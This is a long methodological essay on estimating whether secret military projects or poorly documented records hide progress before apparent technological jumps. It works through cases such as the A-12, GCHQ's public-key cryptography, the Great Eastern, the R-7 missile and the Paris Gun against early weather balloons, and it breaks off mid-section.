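A one-off project usually leaves researchers with nothing to simulate. If a country built a single gun of an unusual design, they have no set of similar guns from which to estimate how often such projects happened or what share of them entered the public record. They may still be able to judge whether people would have noticed such a gun if it had existed. But dividing the number of known projects by a completeness figure means little when only one project is known and the figure comes from ordinary guns.

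## Estimating what secret military projects could have been missed

Nobody can count secret projects the way hurricane researchers count storms, but a researcher can estimate how likely it is that one of them beat the record before a jump. The estimate comes from splitting the question into three smaller ones and looking for evidence on each.

### Three numbers to multiply

The three questions are:

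1. How many secret projects worked on this capability before the jump?
2. What share of them beat the public record of their day?
3. What share of those record-beating projects is still undisclosed?

The expected number of missing records is the number of secret projects, multiplied by the share that beat the public record and the share of those that are still undisclosed. Suppose there were 20 secret projects, 5% of them beat the public record, and 10% of those that did are still undisclosed. The expected number is then 20 × 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.1. If the projects are independent, the chance of at least one missing record is about 1 − e^(−0.1), or roughly 10%.

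The third number is the probability that a secret record-beating project would go undetected, which is one minus the detection probability used earlier to judge silence in the record, here estimated for secret projects. The table shows how the result changes with each input.

| Secret projects | Share beating the record | Share of those undisclosed | Expected missing records | Chance of at least one |
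|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5% | 10% | 0.1 | 10% |
| 40 | 5% | 10% | 0.2 | 18% |
| 20 | 1% | 10% | 0.02 | 2% |
| 20 | 5% | 50% | 0.5 | 39% |
| 40 | 10% | 20% | 0.8 | 55% |
| 10 | 2.5% | 5% | 0.0125 | 1% |

In the last two rows, every input differs from the first row by only a factor of two, but the chance ranges from 1% to 55%. Few researchers could defend an estimate of any of these inputs to within a factor of two, so the result should be a range.

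Multiplying separately for each kind of project and adding the results is safer, because averages can mislead. Suppose 10 of the 20 projects were large and conspicuous, with 2% still undisclosed, and 10 were small and obscure, with 18% still undisclosed. The average undisclosed share is still 10%. If 9% of the large projects and 1% of the small ones beat the record, the average success rate is still 5%, but the expected number of missing records is only 0.036, which means a chance of about 4% that at least one is missing. If the two success rates are swapped, the chance is 15%.

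Secret projects may also be disclosed or kept secret together. If all 20 files are in one archive, and there is a 10% chance that the whole archive is still closed, the expected number of missing records remains 0.1. But the chance of at least one missing record falls to about 6%, because missing records would tend to come in groups.

The best evidence for the second number is the secret projects that governments have since disclosed. If none of 30 such projects beat the public record, the true share of secret projects that did could still be almost 10%, because even with a share that high, a sample of 30 would include none of them about one time in twenty. The disclosed projects may also be unrepresentative, because a government may be quick to boast about its best work or especially slow to reveal it.

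A secret project that beat the record would remove a large jump only if its value fell within the range calculated earlier, so the chance that a secret project removed the jump is even lower than the chance that one beat the record.

### The A-12 and the public speed record

The A-12, the CIA reconnaissance aircraft that secretly beat the official speed record, is a good case for measuring a secrecy lag because the agency has published many dates from its development. According to the CIA, Lockheed began designing a Mach 3 aircraft in April 1958 and signed a contract for twelve A-12s in February 1960. The first one flew in April 1962 from a remote site in Nevada. An A-12 reached Mach 2.16 that November and Mach 3 on 20 July 1963, and in early February 1964 one held Mach 3.2 for ten minutes.

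President Lyndon Johnson announced the aircraft on 29 February 1964. He said that it flew faster than 2,000 mph and above 70,000 feet, and that the project had started in 1959, according to the Washington Star's *Transcript of the President's First TV Press Conference* (1964). By then, the first Mach 3 flight had been secret for about seven months, the aircraft for 22 months and the project for around five years.

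Part of the announcement was a cover story. Johnson called the aircraft the A-11 and said that several were at Edwards Air Force Base in California. None was there, so crews rushed two YF-12As, the Air Force's interceptor version, there from the secret site. No YF-12A had yet flown faster than Mach 2.6, so the speed in the announcement must have come from the CIA's version, which remained secret. A historian who took the statement literally would attribute the correct speed to the wrong aircraft.

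Detailed figures took much longer to emerge. Johnson said that the exact performance would stay classified. In October 2004 the CIA declassified the A-12 chapter of its history of aerial reconnaissance, and in 2007 it released hundreds of documents about the aircraft. Secrecy can therefore delay a rough speed by seven months and a full account by about forty years. For a record series, the relevant lag is the time until someone publishes a figure precise enough to include.

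The official series did not catch up until the YF-12A set its record on 1 May 1965. Johnson's *Statement by the President on the New Speed Records* (1965) gives the earlier Soviet record as 1,665.80 mph. That is roughly Mach 2.5, since Mach 1 is about 660 mph at the heights where these aircraft flew. An A-12 must have passed that speed between November 1962 and July 1963, so the official series was 21 to 30 months late.

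The delay distorted the series only slightly because the series was rising so quickly at the time. But AI Impacts calculates that before 1956 the series had risen by only 16 mph a year. At that rate, the step from the Soviet record to Mach 3 would have been about 20 years of progress. Secret work of the same quality can distort a slow-moving series much more.

### Longer secrets

Some secrets last for decades. In public-key cryptography, anyone can encrypt a message with a published key, but only the holder of a matching private key can read it. James Ellis proposed the idea in January 1970 in an internal report at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, and his colleague Clifford Cocks described a practical method in November 1973. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the idea in 1976. The Department of Defense's *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast* notes that GCHQ did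 not officially disclose its work until 1997.

Ellis's account was released quietly. Blaze (1997), in *secret history of the development of PK crypto*, told a cryptography mailing list on 16 December that it had appeared on a website. Ellis had died a few days before its release, according to *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption* (Schneier, 1998). A government agency's claim to have been first deserves some suspicion, but Times Higher Education's *Going to war over prime numbers* reports that Diffie, who had the most to lose, accepts it. The article also describes a series of six GCHQ papers written between 1970 and 1987.

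GCHQ kept Ellis's idea secret for almost 28 years, but public research was behind for only about six, because Diffie and Hellman found the idea independently. For a record series, the six-year gap matters far more than the 28 years of secrecy. In a field where several groups are working on the same problem, public research tends to catch up long before the secret work is declassified.

The Soviet biological weapons programme shows that even a very large project can stay officially secret for a long time. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning such weapons, then expanded its programme to employ tens of thousands of people, some of them at Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a civilian maker of drugs and vaccines. When anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed more than sixty people, Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Vladimir Pasechnik,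 the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the work to British intelligence. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

The lag was six years, sixteen or nearly twenty, depending on which date counts as disclosure. Foreign governments had good reason to be suspicious after the anthrax outbreak, but a historian can't use their suspicion to put a figure on what the programme had achieved.

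### Secret patents

Patent offices provide a rare way to count secret inventions without knowing what they are. Under US law, the Patent Office must withhold an application under a secrecy order if the head of an interested government agency thinks that publishing it would harm national security. While the order lasts, the office neither publishes the application nor grants a patent (Federal Register, 2025).

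The economist Daniel Gross studied the wartime version of this system in *The Consequences of Invention Secrecy* (2019). During the Second World War, the Patent Office placed about 11,000 applications under secrecy orders, especially in fields such as radar, electronics and synthetic materials. It lifted nearly all the orders at the end of the war, so most of them delayed disclosure by no more than about five years. Gross found that the orders kept sensitive technology out of public view but also reduced and delayed later inventions based on it.

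The second finding matters for measuring jumps. If secrecy slows the public's progress as well as hiding the government's, the public series will show slower progress before the next public record, making that record look like a bigger jump.

Modern secrecy orders last much longer. The Federation of American Scientists (2018) counted 5,792 in force at the end of September 2018, the highest total since 1993. This is the latest count cited here from a specialist monitor. *Your patent sucks*, a transcript of a discussion among patent specialists, gives a more recent figure of 6,543 but does not include the official table.

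The government lifted 77 secrecy orders in fiscal 2018, or 1.3% of those in force at the start of the year. At that pace, the average order would last about 75 years. The year before, it lifted only 28, and the Federation of American Scientists notes that most orders are renewed year after year. The short lags of the Second World War are therefore a poor guide to how long later secrets stay hidden.

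Using 5,792 as the number of secret projects in the three-factor estimate would be a mistake. Each order covers an application, which may describe a device that nobody built, and several applications may come from one project. The Federation of American Scientists calls such totals "opaque and unrevealing". The totals also leave out secret inventions for which nobody filed an application.

### Why known lags are too short

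All the lags above come from secrets that have been disclosed. Suppose half of all secret projects become public after 10 years and the other half after 50. A researcher who looks in 2020 at projects from 1980 onwards will find only those with the 10-year lag, and will conclude that secrets last 10 years on average, when the true average is 30.

Statisticians call such data right-truncated, because cases with long lags haven't had time to enter the sample. Epidemiologists faced the same problem early in the AIDS epidemic, when they tried to estimate how long the disease took to develop but could observe only patients who had already fallen ill.

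The standard correction compares each lag only with projects old enough to have shown it. In this invented example, a researcher in 2020 has found 23 formerly secret projects from three years.

| Year of project | Disclosed within 20 years | Disclosed after 20–40 years | Disclosed after 40–60 years | Known by 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 10 |
| 1980 | 5 | 3 | Too early | 8 |
| 2000 | 5 | Too early | Too early | 5 |

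At first sight, 15 of the 23 projects, or 65%, became public within 20 years. The correction has four steps:

1. Start with the longest lags. Only the 1960 projects are old enough to have lags of more than 40 years, and 8 of those 10 became public within 40 years, or 80%.
2. Move to the next group. The 1960 and 1980 projects are both old enough to have lags of 20 to 40 years. Of the 16 that became public within 40 years, 10 did so within 20, or 62.5%.
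3. Multiply the two shares. This gives 0.8 × 0.625, so 50% of projects become public within 20 years, not 65%.
4. Divide the known projects from each year by the share that should be public by now. For 1980 this is 8/0.8, or 10 projects. For 2000 it is 5/0.5, also 10.

The estimate is therefore 30 projects in total, 7 of which are still secret. The average lag, using the middle of each range, rises from about 19 years to 24.

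The result also gives the third number for the three-factor estimate. It is 20% for projects from 1980 and 50% for those from 2000, so a single figure for both would be wrong. Ideally the researcher would repeat the calculation using only projects that beat a record, though there will rarely be enough of them.

The correction can't detect disclosure lags longer than the time since the oldest projects in the data. It assumes that the ten known projects from 1960 were the only ones that year. If a fifth of all projects never become public, there were 12.5 projects in each year on average, and 14 or 15 are missing in total instead of 7. The method also assumes that governments release secrets at a steady pace, which isn't true when there is a mass release like the one at the end of the Second World War.

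For events more than a century ago, truncation is a smaller problem, because most secrets that would ever be released have had time to come out. Lost and destroyed files matter more, because waiting longer will not recover test reports if an army burned the only copies.

### How quickly secrets leak

Another way to estimate the third number is to ask how likely an insider would have been to talk. The physicist David Grimes built a simple model of this in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (2016) to test conspiracy claims, such as that NASA faked the Moon landings. The model applies equally well to a secret weapons project.

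Grimes assumes that each person who knows the secret has the same small probability, p, of exposing it in any year, whether deliberately or by accident, and that one leak is enough. If N people know the secret for t years, the probability of exposure is:

L = 1 − e^(−t(1 − (1 − p)^N))

He estimated p from three secrets that came out. He assumed that each had at least a 50% chance of being exposed by the time it was, and solved the formula for the smallest p consistent with this.

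| Exposed secret | People | Years | Leaks per million people per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, the US National Security Agency's internet surveillance | 30,000 | 6 | 4.09 |
| The Tuskegee study, which left men with syphilis untreated | 6,700 | 25 | 4.20 |
| Unsound forensic testing at the FBI | 500 | 6 | 245 |

All three leak rates follow from his figures. For PRISM, the annual chance of exposure has to be ln 2/6, or about 11.6%. If 30,000 people each keep the secret for a year with probability 1 − p, then (1 − p)^30,000 must equal 0.884, so p is 4.09 in a million.

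The results for a small and a very large project are very different:

| Project | Chance of exposure at 4.09 per million | At 245 per million |
|---|---|---|
| 50 people for 30 years | 0.6% | 31% |
| 100,000 people for 10 years | 97% | Almost 100% |

The model therefore gives a fairly clear answer for the large project. The result for the small project depends heavily on the leak rate, so the model shows only that the project would probably stay secret.

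The original formula was wrong for groups whose size changes. Grimes calculated that as the people who knew a secret died, the probability that it had ever been exposed would fall, which is impossible. Readers pointed out the flaw within days in PLOS ONE's *Reader Comments* (2016). Grimes's *Correction* (2016) replaces the single annual risk with the sum of the changing risks over time, so the probability can no longer fall. His results for groups of constant size, including the calculations above, did not change. He later used the corrected version in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*.

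The correction doesn't address a smaller oddity in the model, which allows at most one expected leak a year, however many people are involved, because 1 − (1 − p)^N can never exceed one. Grimes assumes that a faked Moon landing would involve 411,000 people and finds that exposure would be 95% likely after 3.7 years. Using N × p as the expected number of leaks a year would reduce this to 1.8 years. The two versions give nearly identical results for small projects.

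The choice of cases is a more serious weakness. Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, objects that Grimes studied only secrets that came out, and that nobody can know how many stayed secret. This is the truncation problem again, and it can greatly inflate the estimated leak rate. PRISM involved 30,000 people for six years, or 180,000 person-years, and was exposed once. If nine other programmes of the same size and length remain secret, there was one exposure in 1.8 million person-years, and the leak rate is a tenth as high.

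Grimes accepts that his cases may have biased the leak rate upwards, but thinks his high estimates of how many people were involved more than made up for this. For PRISM, he counted the agency's entire staff. If only 300 of them knew about the programme, the leak rate would be a hundred times higher. The size of neither error is known, so there is no good reason to think they cancel out.

Hagen also reports the philosopher M Dentith's point that none of the three whistleblowers was a conspirator. Edward Snowden, for example, found out about PRISM and exposed it. Hagen thinks Grimes could reply that all three worked for the institutions involved. But then the relevant number is how many people could have found out, which depends more on how the institution divided up its work than on its total staff. The Tuskegee researchers published their results in medical journals, so that case is weak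 evidence of how long people keep real secrets.

Grimes's model also deliberately leaves out discovery by outsiders, which may be a greater risk than a leak for a machine that flies or explodes. About 1,800 people eventually worked at the A-12's test site. If that many had known about the aircraft for the two years before its announcement, the chance of a leak under the model would be anywhere from 1% to 51%. But officials also worried that airline crews had seen the aircraft, that the editor of *Aviation Week* knew about secret work at Lockheed, and that a crash could reveal the project.

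### What limits hidden progress

Military projects also leave traces that don't depend on anyone being disloyal. The most reliable come from weapons used in war, because the enemy has a strong reason to work out what they can do. The CIA had hoped its earlier spy plane, the U-2, could fly over the Soviet Union safely for up to two years, but Soviet radar tracked it from its first mission. An enemy's reports are particularly useful to historians because the country that owned the weapon couldn't censor them.

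Tests are harder to interpret. At full speed the A-12 needed at least 86 miles to turn, so it flew over a huge area outside the restricted zone. People complained about sonic booms, and the CIA finds a strong correlation between the aircraft's flights and UFO reports. Very few of these witnesses could have identified what they saw. When an A-12 crashed in May 1963, officials told the press that it was an F-105, an ordinary fighter, and made witnesses sign secrecy agreements. Air defence commanders arranged for radar stations not to report the flights. A search for missing tests should therefore include unexplained sightings and oddly brief accident reports.

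Large projects also need money. By November 1963 the CIA had spent $400 million on the aircraft and needed another $300 million, and the Defense Department worried that it couldn't explain the Air Force's share. Even so, few politicians knew. According to a *Los Angeles Times* story reproduced by This Day in Aviation, the House had approved $40 million for a better interceptor only ten days before the announcement, apparently unaware that one existed. Under *Memorandum From the President's Special Assistant for National Security Affairs (Bundy)* (1964), only congressional leaders with special clearances could hear the details first. Budgets can reveal a large project to later historians, but a lack of public debate at the time is weak evidence that no project existed.

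Successful secret projects usually have successors. Johnson announced the SR-71, a heavier relative of the A-12, in July 1964, and the Air Force flew it until 1989. It would have been hard to explain if nothing before it had flown at Mach 3. Experts can make such inferences quickly. Butz's *A-11*, a magazine article from the month after the announcement, used open technical literature to work out what the aircraft could and could not be. If someone had secretly reached 400 units in 1905, later machines from the same workshop should have started from about that level.

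Ideas on paper leave none of these traces. Convair's FISH, a rival design to the A-12, was supposed to reach Mach 4.2, but it was never built because the Air Force cancelled the bomber that would have launched it. Many such designs could remain hidden in company files. They don't belong in a record series for aircraft speed, which counts only speeds that were reached. But in mathematics and cryptography the result on paper is the achievement, which is why GCHQ could keep a major advance secret for so long with so little effort.

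Omitting untested prototypes does not distort a record series either. The difficult cases are weapons that a small project built, tested successfully a few times and then abandoned. These are easy to miss because they needed little money, no enemy saw them, and they had no successors. A researcher might reasonably assume that 30% or more of them are still undisclosed, compared with perhaps 1% of weapons used in war.

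For small, abandoned aircraft projects, the second number in the estimate should be low, because reaching a record speed takes a lot of testing. The A-12 took 15 months of flights to reach Mach 3, and only 80 of the fleet's 1,234 flights by early 1965 had been that fast. A project that lost its funding after a few flights would probably never have approached its designers' target. A crew may be able to fire a new gun at close to full power early in its trials, so small, abandoned projects are a greater concern for German naval and long-range guns than for aircraft.

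## Setting limits when the gap cannot be filled

A researcher who can neither find the missing records nor estimate how many there are may still be able to show that a jump was at least a certain size. AI Impacts does this for a ship and a missile. It found no way to do so for Atlantic crossings between 1493 and 1841, and left that period out.

### The *Great Eastern* and the Royal Navy

The steamship *Great Eastern* measured 22,990 tons at its launch in 1858, according to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in ship size*. AI Impacts has no long series for the world's largest ships, but it has one for the Royal Navy's largest battleships, which grew from 1,522 tons in 1637 to 3,853 tons in 1855.

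AI Impacts argues that the navy series is enough. The world's largest ship can never be smaller than the navy's largest, and shortly before 1858 the two were the same. Call the world's largest W and the navy's largest R, at an early date 0 and a later date 1. Since W0 ≥ R0 and W1 = R1:

W1 − W0 ≤ R1 − R0

(W1 − W0)/(t1 − t0) ≤ (R1 − R0)/(t1 − t0)

The world trend was therefore no steeper than the navy's. The same holds for exponential growth if W and R are logarithms. A slower prior rate makes a jump bigger, so the navy's rate gives the smallest possible jump.

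The navy's ships grew by about 0.43% a year from 1637 to 1855. At that rate, going from 3,853 to 22,990 tons would take 419 years. It actually took three years, so the jump is 416 years, which is AI Impacts' figure. Using displacement, the weight of water a ship pushes aside, AI Impacts gets 407 years.

The two series weren't quite equal, though. The ship-size study relies on the RMS *Persia*, a civilian liner that was the largest ship in the world when it launched in 1855. It measured 3,996 tons, slightly more than the navy's largest ship. This barely weakens the argument, because the researcher can use the *Persia*'s size for W1 and keep the navy's for W0. World growth was then at most 0.44% a year, and the jump was at least 392 years.

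A bigger problem is that the largest ship afloat in 1855 wasn't the largest ever built. The American clipper *Great Republic* measured 4,555 tons when launched in 1853, but its owners had rebuilt it at 3,357 tons by 1855. The *Baron of Renfrew*, a wooden ship from Quebec, measured 5,294 tons in 1825. Its owners planned to sail it to England once, take it apart and sell the timber without paying import duty, but it broke up before completing the voyage. AI Impacts thought it unlikely that earlier civilian ships were also big, and included neither of these ships.

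The tonnages are comparable. AI Impacts uses builder's old measurement, an estimate of cargo capacity from a ship's length L and width B in feet:

tons = (L − 3B/5) × B × (B/2) / 94

For the *Baron of Renfrew*, at 304 by 61 feet, this gives 5,292 tons, almost exactly the recorded figure. The table shows how each candidate for the previous record changes the minimum jump. The last row is for an imaginary ship just large enough to reduce that jump to a hundred years.

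| Previous largest ship | Launched | Tons | Fastest possible growth since 1637 | Smallest possible jump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Marlborough* (Royal Navy) | 1855 | 3,853 | 0.43% a year | 416 years |
| *Persia* | 1855 | 3,996 | 0.44% a year | 392 years |
| *Great Republic* | 1853 | 4,555 | 0.51% a year | 314 years |
| *Baron of Renfrew* | 1825 | 5,294 | 0.66% a year | 188 years |
| Imaginary ship | 1857 | 9,800 | 0.85% a year | 100 years |

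The premise was wrong, but the jump is still large. A missing ship of 9,800 tons is also implausible. One history that AI Impacts quotes puts the practical limits for large wooden ships at about 340 feet long and 60 feet wide, which works out to roughly 5,800 tons, so the missing ship would have to be iron. It would also have to be about two and a half times the size of the *Persia* and go unmentioned by everyone who compared the *Great Eastern* with its predecessors.

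The argument is weaker on the choice of period. All of these figures measure growth from 1637. If growth is measured from 1804 instead, when the navy's largest ship was 2,530 tons, the size of the *Baron of Renfrew* limits it to at most 3.5% a year, and the smallest possible jump is only nine years. The longer period seems more sensible here, because AI Impacts notes that a steep stretch can look like noise in a flatter trend after a few slow years, and no known ship beat the *Baron of Renfrew* for 33 years.

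The proof also limits the average rate but not the shape of the curve. In the hyperbola that shrinks the jump to 11 years, 1/tons³ falls in a straight line to zero in about 1869, when the predicted size becomes infinite. No ship launched in 1858 could be more than 11 years ahead of that curve, however big it was. But no ship exceeded the *Great Eastern*'s gross tonnage until 1901, so the hyperbola can't have described ship sizes for long after 1858.

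### The first intercontinental missile

For the *Great Eastern*, the new value was well known and the uncertainty was in the earlier trend, but for the first intercontinental missile the uncertainty is in the new value.

AI Impacts' *Historic trends in long-range military payload delivery* tracks the fastest average speed at which anyone could have carried a weapon across the Atlantic. Before 1957 the record was 288 knots, set by a Lockheed Constellation aircraft in 1945. In August 1957 the Soviet Union successfully tested the R-7, the first intercontinental ballistic missile. AI Impacts thinks early missiles averaged at least 5,000 knots, and more likely about 10,000.

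The record had been rising by about 18.1 knots a year since 1937. At that rate, the jump is about 524 years if the R-7 averaged 10,000 knots, and 248 years if it averaged 5,000. Rearranging the jump formula gives the speed at which it would be exactly a hundred years:

V2 = V1 + r(T + t2 − t1) = 287.5 + 18.11 × (100 + 11.9) ≈ 2,314 knots

AI Impacts then asks how far a missile that slow could fly. A ballistic missile is unpowered for most of its flight, so AI Impacts treats it like a thrown stone:

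1. On flat ground without air resistance, a launch angle of 45 degrees gives the longest range for a given launch speed.
2. At 45 degrees, the launch speed is √2 times the horizontal speed. For 2,314 knots this is about 3,270 knots, or 1,682 metres per second.
3. The range is the square of the launch speed divided by gravity: 1,682²/9.81, or about 288 km.

The Earth's curvature makes little difference over such a short distance, and air resistance would only shorten the flight. A missile slow enough to avoid a large jump would therefore have fallen into the sea less than 300 km from its launch site.

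Grace instead calculates the minimum speed a rocket would need to make the crossing. The shortest route is about 1,600 miles (2,575 km), which requires a horizontal speed of roughly 7,000 knots. Even at that speed, the jump is more than 350 years. Rockets could have improved steadily for decades without appearing in this series, then entered it at a speed far above that of any aircraft.

The result depends on the launch angle. A missile fired more steeply stays in the air longer, so it can cover the same distance at a lower horizontal speed, but it needs a higher launch speed. AI Impacts assumes designers chose the path that used the least fuel, which is reasonable for an early missile with little power to spare.

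AI Impacts' verdict depends much more on using a linear trend. If the trend is exponential from 1937, the R-7 was only about 28 years ahead of it. If it is exponential from 1841, the R-7 was about 101 years ahead, which barely counts as a large jump. Someone who prefers the steeper 1937 trend can reject the verdict without disputing any of the physics.

The calculation also can't rule out an earlier pilotless craft. AI Impacts says it couldn't find one, but that is limited reassurance given how secret missile projects were. With the rate re-estimated, a craft that crossed in 1956 at between about 1,710 and 2,300 knots would leave no large jump in either year. A ballistic missile would have fallen short at that speed, so the craft would have needed power for most of the journey. AI Impacts gives 1,867 knots for BrahMos, a much later weapon that is reportedly the fastest supersonic cruise missile.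 A craft that fast with the range to cross an ocean seems very unlikely in 1956.

An unknown earlier craft did undermine a similar argument about Concorde, the supersonic airliner. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic passenger travel* reports a 19-year jump when Concorde crossed the Atlantic at 1,035 knots in 1973. The researchers had found no new records for the previous fifteen years. To limit how fast any missed subsonic crossing could have been, they used a subsonic record from 1979, which must have beaten every earlier one. Even if someone had reached that speed in 1965, Concorde would still be about twenty years ahead.

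This doesn't cover supersonic aircraft. AI Impacts couldn't find a supersonic Atlantic crossing before Concorde's, but didn't rule one out. An American bomber, the B-58, made one in May 1961, flying from New York to Paris at more than 900 knots. Adding that flight to the record moves the jump to 1961 and leaves no jump at Concorde.

### Atlantic crossings from 1493 to 1841

Records of Atlantic crossings are plentiful from 1841, because passenger steamers were competing for the Blue Riband, an unofficial title for the fastest liner in regular service. For the period between Columbus's second voyage in 1493 and 1841, AI Impacts had to rely on the SlaveVoyages database. It combined the database's voyages with the distances between ports and found only three record crossings.

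All three voyages were far faster than the others. AI Impacts suspected errors in the records, a different type of ship, or unusual circumstances. If the ships were unusual, ships outside the slave trade had probably gone faster still. AI Impacts had no data on those ships, so it did not calculate any jumps for the period.

The argument used for the *Great Eastern* doesn't work here. Slave ships give a minimum for the fastest crossing, just as navy ships give a minimum for the largest ship. But the argument also requires a date when a slave ship was known to be the fastest ship of any kind, or close to it, and the researchers didn't have one.

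Shipping Wonders of the World, a popular history, claims that slavers were the only fast ships on the Atlantic in the early days. If better evidence confirmed this for a specific period, the slave voyages could stand in for the missing series. The three outliers would still need checking against logs or port records. Good records of mail ships and naval vessels would be more useful, because they would show directly whether other ships were faster.

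The speeds at either end of the gap don't show whether there was a jump. AI Impacts' data give about 2.7 knots for around the year 1000, 5.8 knots for 1493 and 11 knots for 1841. At the rate before 1493, the gain during the gap amounts to about 830 years of progress. It could all have come in an enormous jump soon after 1493, or it could have been spread evenly, with about 1.4 years of extra progress each year and no jump. The averaging argument guarantees only those 1.4 years.

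Some crossings inside the gap are well documented. IEEE Spectrum's *Crossing the Atlantic* describes the steamship *Sirius* reaching New York in April 1838 at an average of 14.87 km/h, or about 8 knots. The larger *Great Western* arrived the next day, having crossed in three fewer days. AI Impacts could perhaps have started its series with these ships, but that would have shortened the 348-year gap by only three years.

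AI Impacts still used the slave voyages to estimate the long-term trend against which it judged later records. The later jumps appear whether it keeps the three outliers or replaces them with slower, more believable voyages. The first non-stop transatlantic flight in 1919, for example, was a jump of 351 years. Data too poor to show whether a jump occurred in their own period may still be good enough for judging later jumps.

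### Reporting the result

How a researcher should report a limit depends on where the plausible values lie. For the R-7, they all fall above the hundred-year threshold if the trend is linear, so a researcher can report a large jump of roughly 250 to 520 years and state which trend was assumed. AI Impacts gives a best estimate of around 500 years and a minimum of 100, so readers can see that the finding of a large jump doesn't depend on the best estimate.

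For the *Great Eastern*, the researcher can report a jump of at least 188 years over the exponential trend since 1637, provided that no ship larger than the *Baron of Renfrew* is missing from the record. This figure is a minimum, not a best guess, so averaging it with ordinary estimates for other jumps would make the average too low.

When the plausible values run from no jump to a very large one, as they do for crossings from 1493 to 1841, the researcher should report the result as inconclusive rather than as no jump. Anyone calculating how often jumps happen should therefore leave those 348 years out of the total.

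AI Impacts words its claims carefully, reporting "at least seven" jumps in its passenger study and stating which years its missile study covers. Charts need the same care, because a straight line from 1493 to 1841 looks like three and a half centuries of steady progress. It is better to leave that period blank.

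## Worked case: the Paris Gun and the altitude record

The altitude record is also poorly documented from 1893 to 1918, but old newspapers and meteorologists' writings fill much of the gap. Weather balloons, not secret weapons, set the missing records, and including them removes most of the jump that AI Impacts found for the Paris Gun.

### The original finding

AI Impacts tracks the greatest height any man-made object has reached above its launch site. The deliberately broad definition includes thrown rocks and debris from an exploding gunpowder store, but excludes objects tied to birds. The researchers found six jumps of more than ten years' progress since 1783.

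| Year | Object | Height | Jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1784 | Balloon | 4,000 m | 1,032 years |
| 1803 | Balloon | 7,280 m | 1,693 years |
| 1918 | Paris Gun | 42,300 m | 227 years |
| 1942 | V-2, a German ballistic missile | 85,000 m | 120 years |
| 1944 | V-2 | 174,600 m | 11 years |
| 1957 | Pellets fired into orbit around the sun | 864,000 km after one day | 35 years |

The Paris Gun could fire a 106 kg shell 130 km. AI Impacts took the shell's peak height of 42,300 m from Wikipedia, and this figure is at least consistent with the range. Without air resistance or the Earth's curvature, a shell fired at 52 degrees that lands 130 km away would peak at about 42 km.

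The 227-year figure comes from extending a straight line through two earlier records. A hydrogen balloon reached 2,700 m in December 1783, and a 38 cm German naval gun known as "Max" reached about 16,960 m in 1914, so the record rose by an average of about 110 m a year. The Paris Gun added another 25,340 m, which would have taken 231 years at that rate but took four, or 227 fewer.

An exponential trend through the same two records gives a jump of only about 61 years. Finding a large jump therefore depended on choosing a linear trend, even before anyone looked for missing data.

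### How AI Impacts judged its data

AI Impacts began with Wikipedia's list of flight altitude records, which covered balloons and aircraft, including some unmanned balloons. The list included two cannon projectiles but not Max. AI Impacts reasoned that cannon projectiles probably aren't flights, so Wikipedia's editors had not tried to list them all. Military projectiles therefore seemed the most likely omission between the late 1700s and the first space rockets. The researchers searched for these separately, and Max was the only one they found from before the Paris Gun.

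They thought they could easily have missed guns similar to Max, but not ones that fired much higher. The heights reached by the guns they knew of rose in a fairly straight line and stayed well below the balloon record until about 1900. So an unknown gun that beat the balloons would have been surprising in 1850, but less so between 1900 and 1918.

AI Impacts accepts in a note that there may have been enough gradual progress between 1893 and 1918 that the Paris Gun was not a substantial jump, but its researchers considered it "fairly unlikely" that they would have found no sign of such progress.

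They also used the averaging argument to show that at least one of the four years after 1914 must have had more than fifty years of extra progress, compared with about 85 years for the balloon of 1803.

The height of the 1803 balloon flight is itself doubtful. Étienne Robertson claimed it after flying from Hamburg with a music teacher. The U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission's *Early Scientific Balloons* gives his height as 7,171 m, but reports that others were sceptical because he described the effects of altitude so outlandishly and because the balloon seemed too small to have carried two people that high.

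A year later the scientist Joseph Louis Gay-Lussac reached 7,010 m alone. If we use his flight instead of Robertson's, the jump falls from 1,693 years to about 1,550, and the guarantee from 85 extra years to about 75. The conclusion that progress was extremely fast around that time doesn't depend on Robertson's honesty.

The argument about the Paris Gun is weaker because it assumes that Max held the altitude record in 1914, and weather balloons had already gone much higher by then.

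### Weather balloons before the gun

Meteorologists studied the upper air with small unmanned balloons called sounding balloons. A typical one was a silk or rubber bag about six feet (1.8 m) across, filled with hydrogen. It carried a meteorograph, an instrument that recorded pressure, temperature, humidity and wind. The balloon rose until it burst or collapsed, and a parachute brought the instrument down.

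French sounding balloons approached 15,240 m from 1893, according to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission. Later sounding balloons went much higher. *Twenty-Three Miles High* (1914), an article in New Zealand's King Country Chronicle, gives 30,400 m for a balloon launched at Huron, South Dakota, on 1 September 1910.

*The Aviator and the Weather Bureau* (Carpenter, 1917) describes a series of balloon launches at Avalon, on an island off California, in the summer of 1913. Carpenter, a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau, was there for some of them. A balloon launched on 30 July reached 32,643 m, an American record. Another, launched three days earlier, reached 23,870 m, which was not a record but was still 40% higher than Max would fire a year later. NOAA, the US weather and ocean agency, has a photograph of that earlier launch.

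The highest balloon came from Pavia, Italy. The earliest report cited here, *Explorers of the Air* (Kaipara and Waitemata Echo, 3 April 1914), said that a balloon had "lately" reached 121,000 feet, or about 36,900 m. The King Country Chronicle gave 37,000 m that September. Puig's *A proposit de les ascensions a l'estratosfera del professor Piccard* (1932), an article in a Catalan science journal, says that a balloon launched by a Professor Gamba reached 37,700 m in 1912. Puig places Gamba's observatory in Padua, not Pavia, but the heights are so similar that this is almost certainly the same flight.

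Neither newspaper dates the launch. The King Country Chronicle names Huron as the previous best, although the Avalon balloon had beaten Huron's height in July 1913. That would make sense if the Pavia balloon flew before then, as Puig's date implies, but this is weak evidence for the earlier date because the journalist may not have heard about Avalon. The calculations below therefore use both 37,700 m in 1912 and 37,000 m at the start of 1914.

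### Could the balloon heights be wrong?

None of the three accounts of the Pavia flight gives a margin of error. The meteorograph measured pressure with an aneroid barometer, and meteorologists calculated the height from the pressure. At high altitudes, the pressure is so low that a small error in measuring it makes a large difference to the calculated height.

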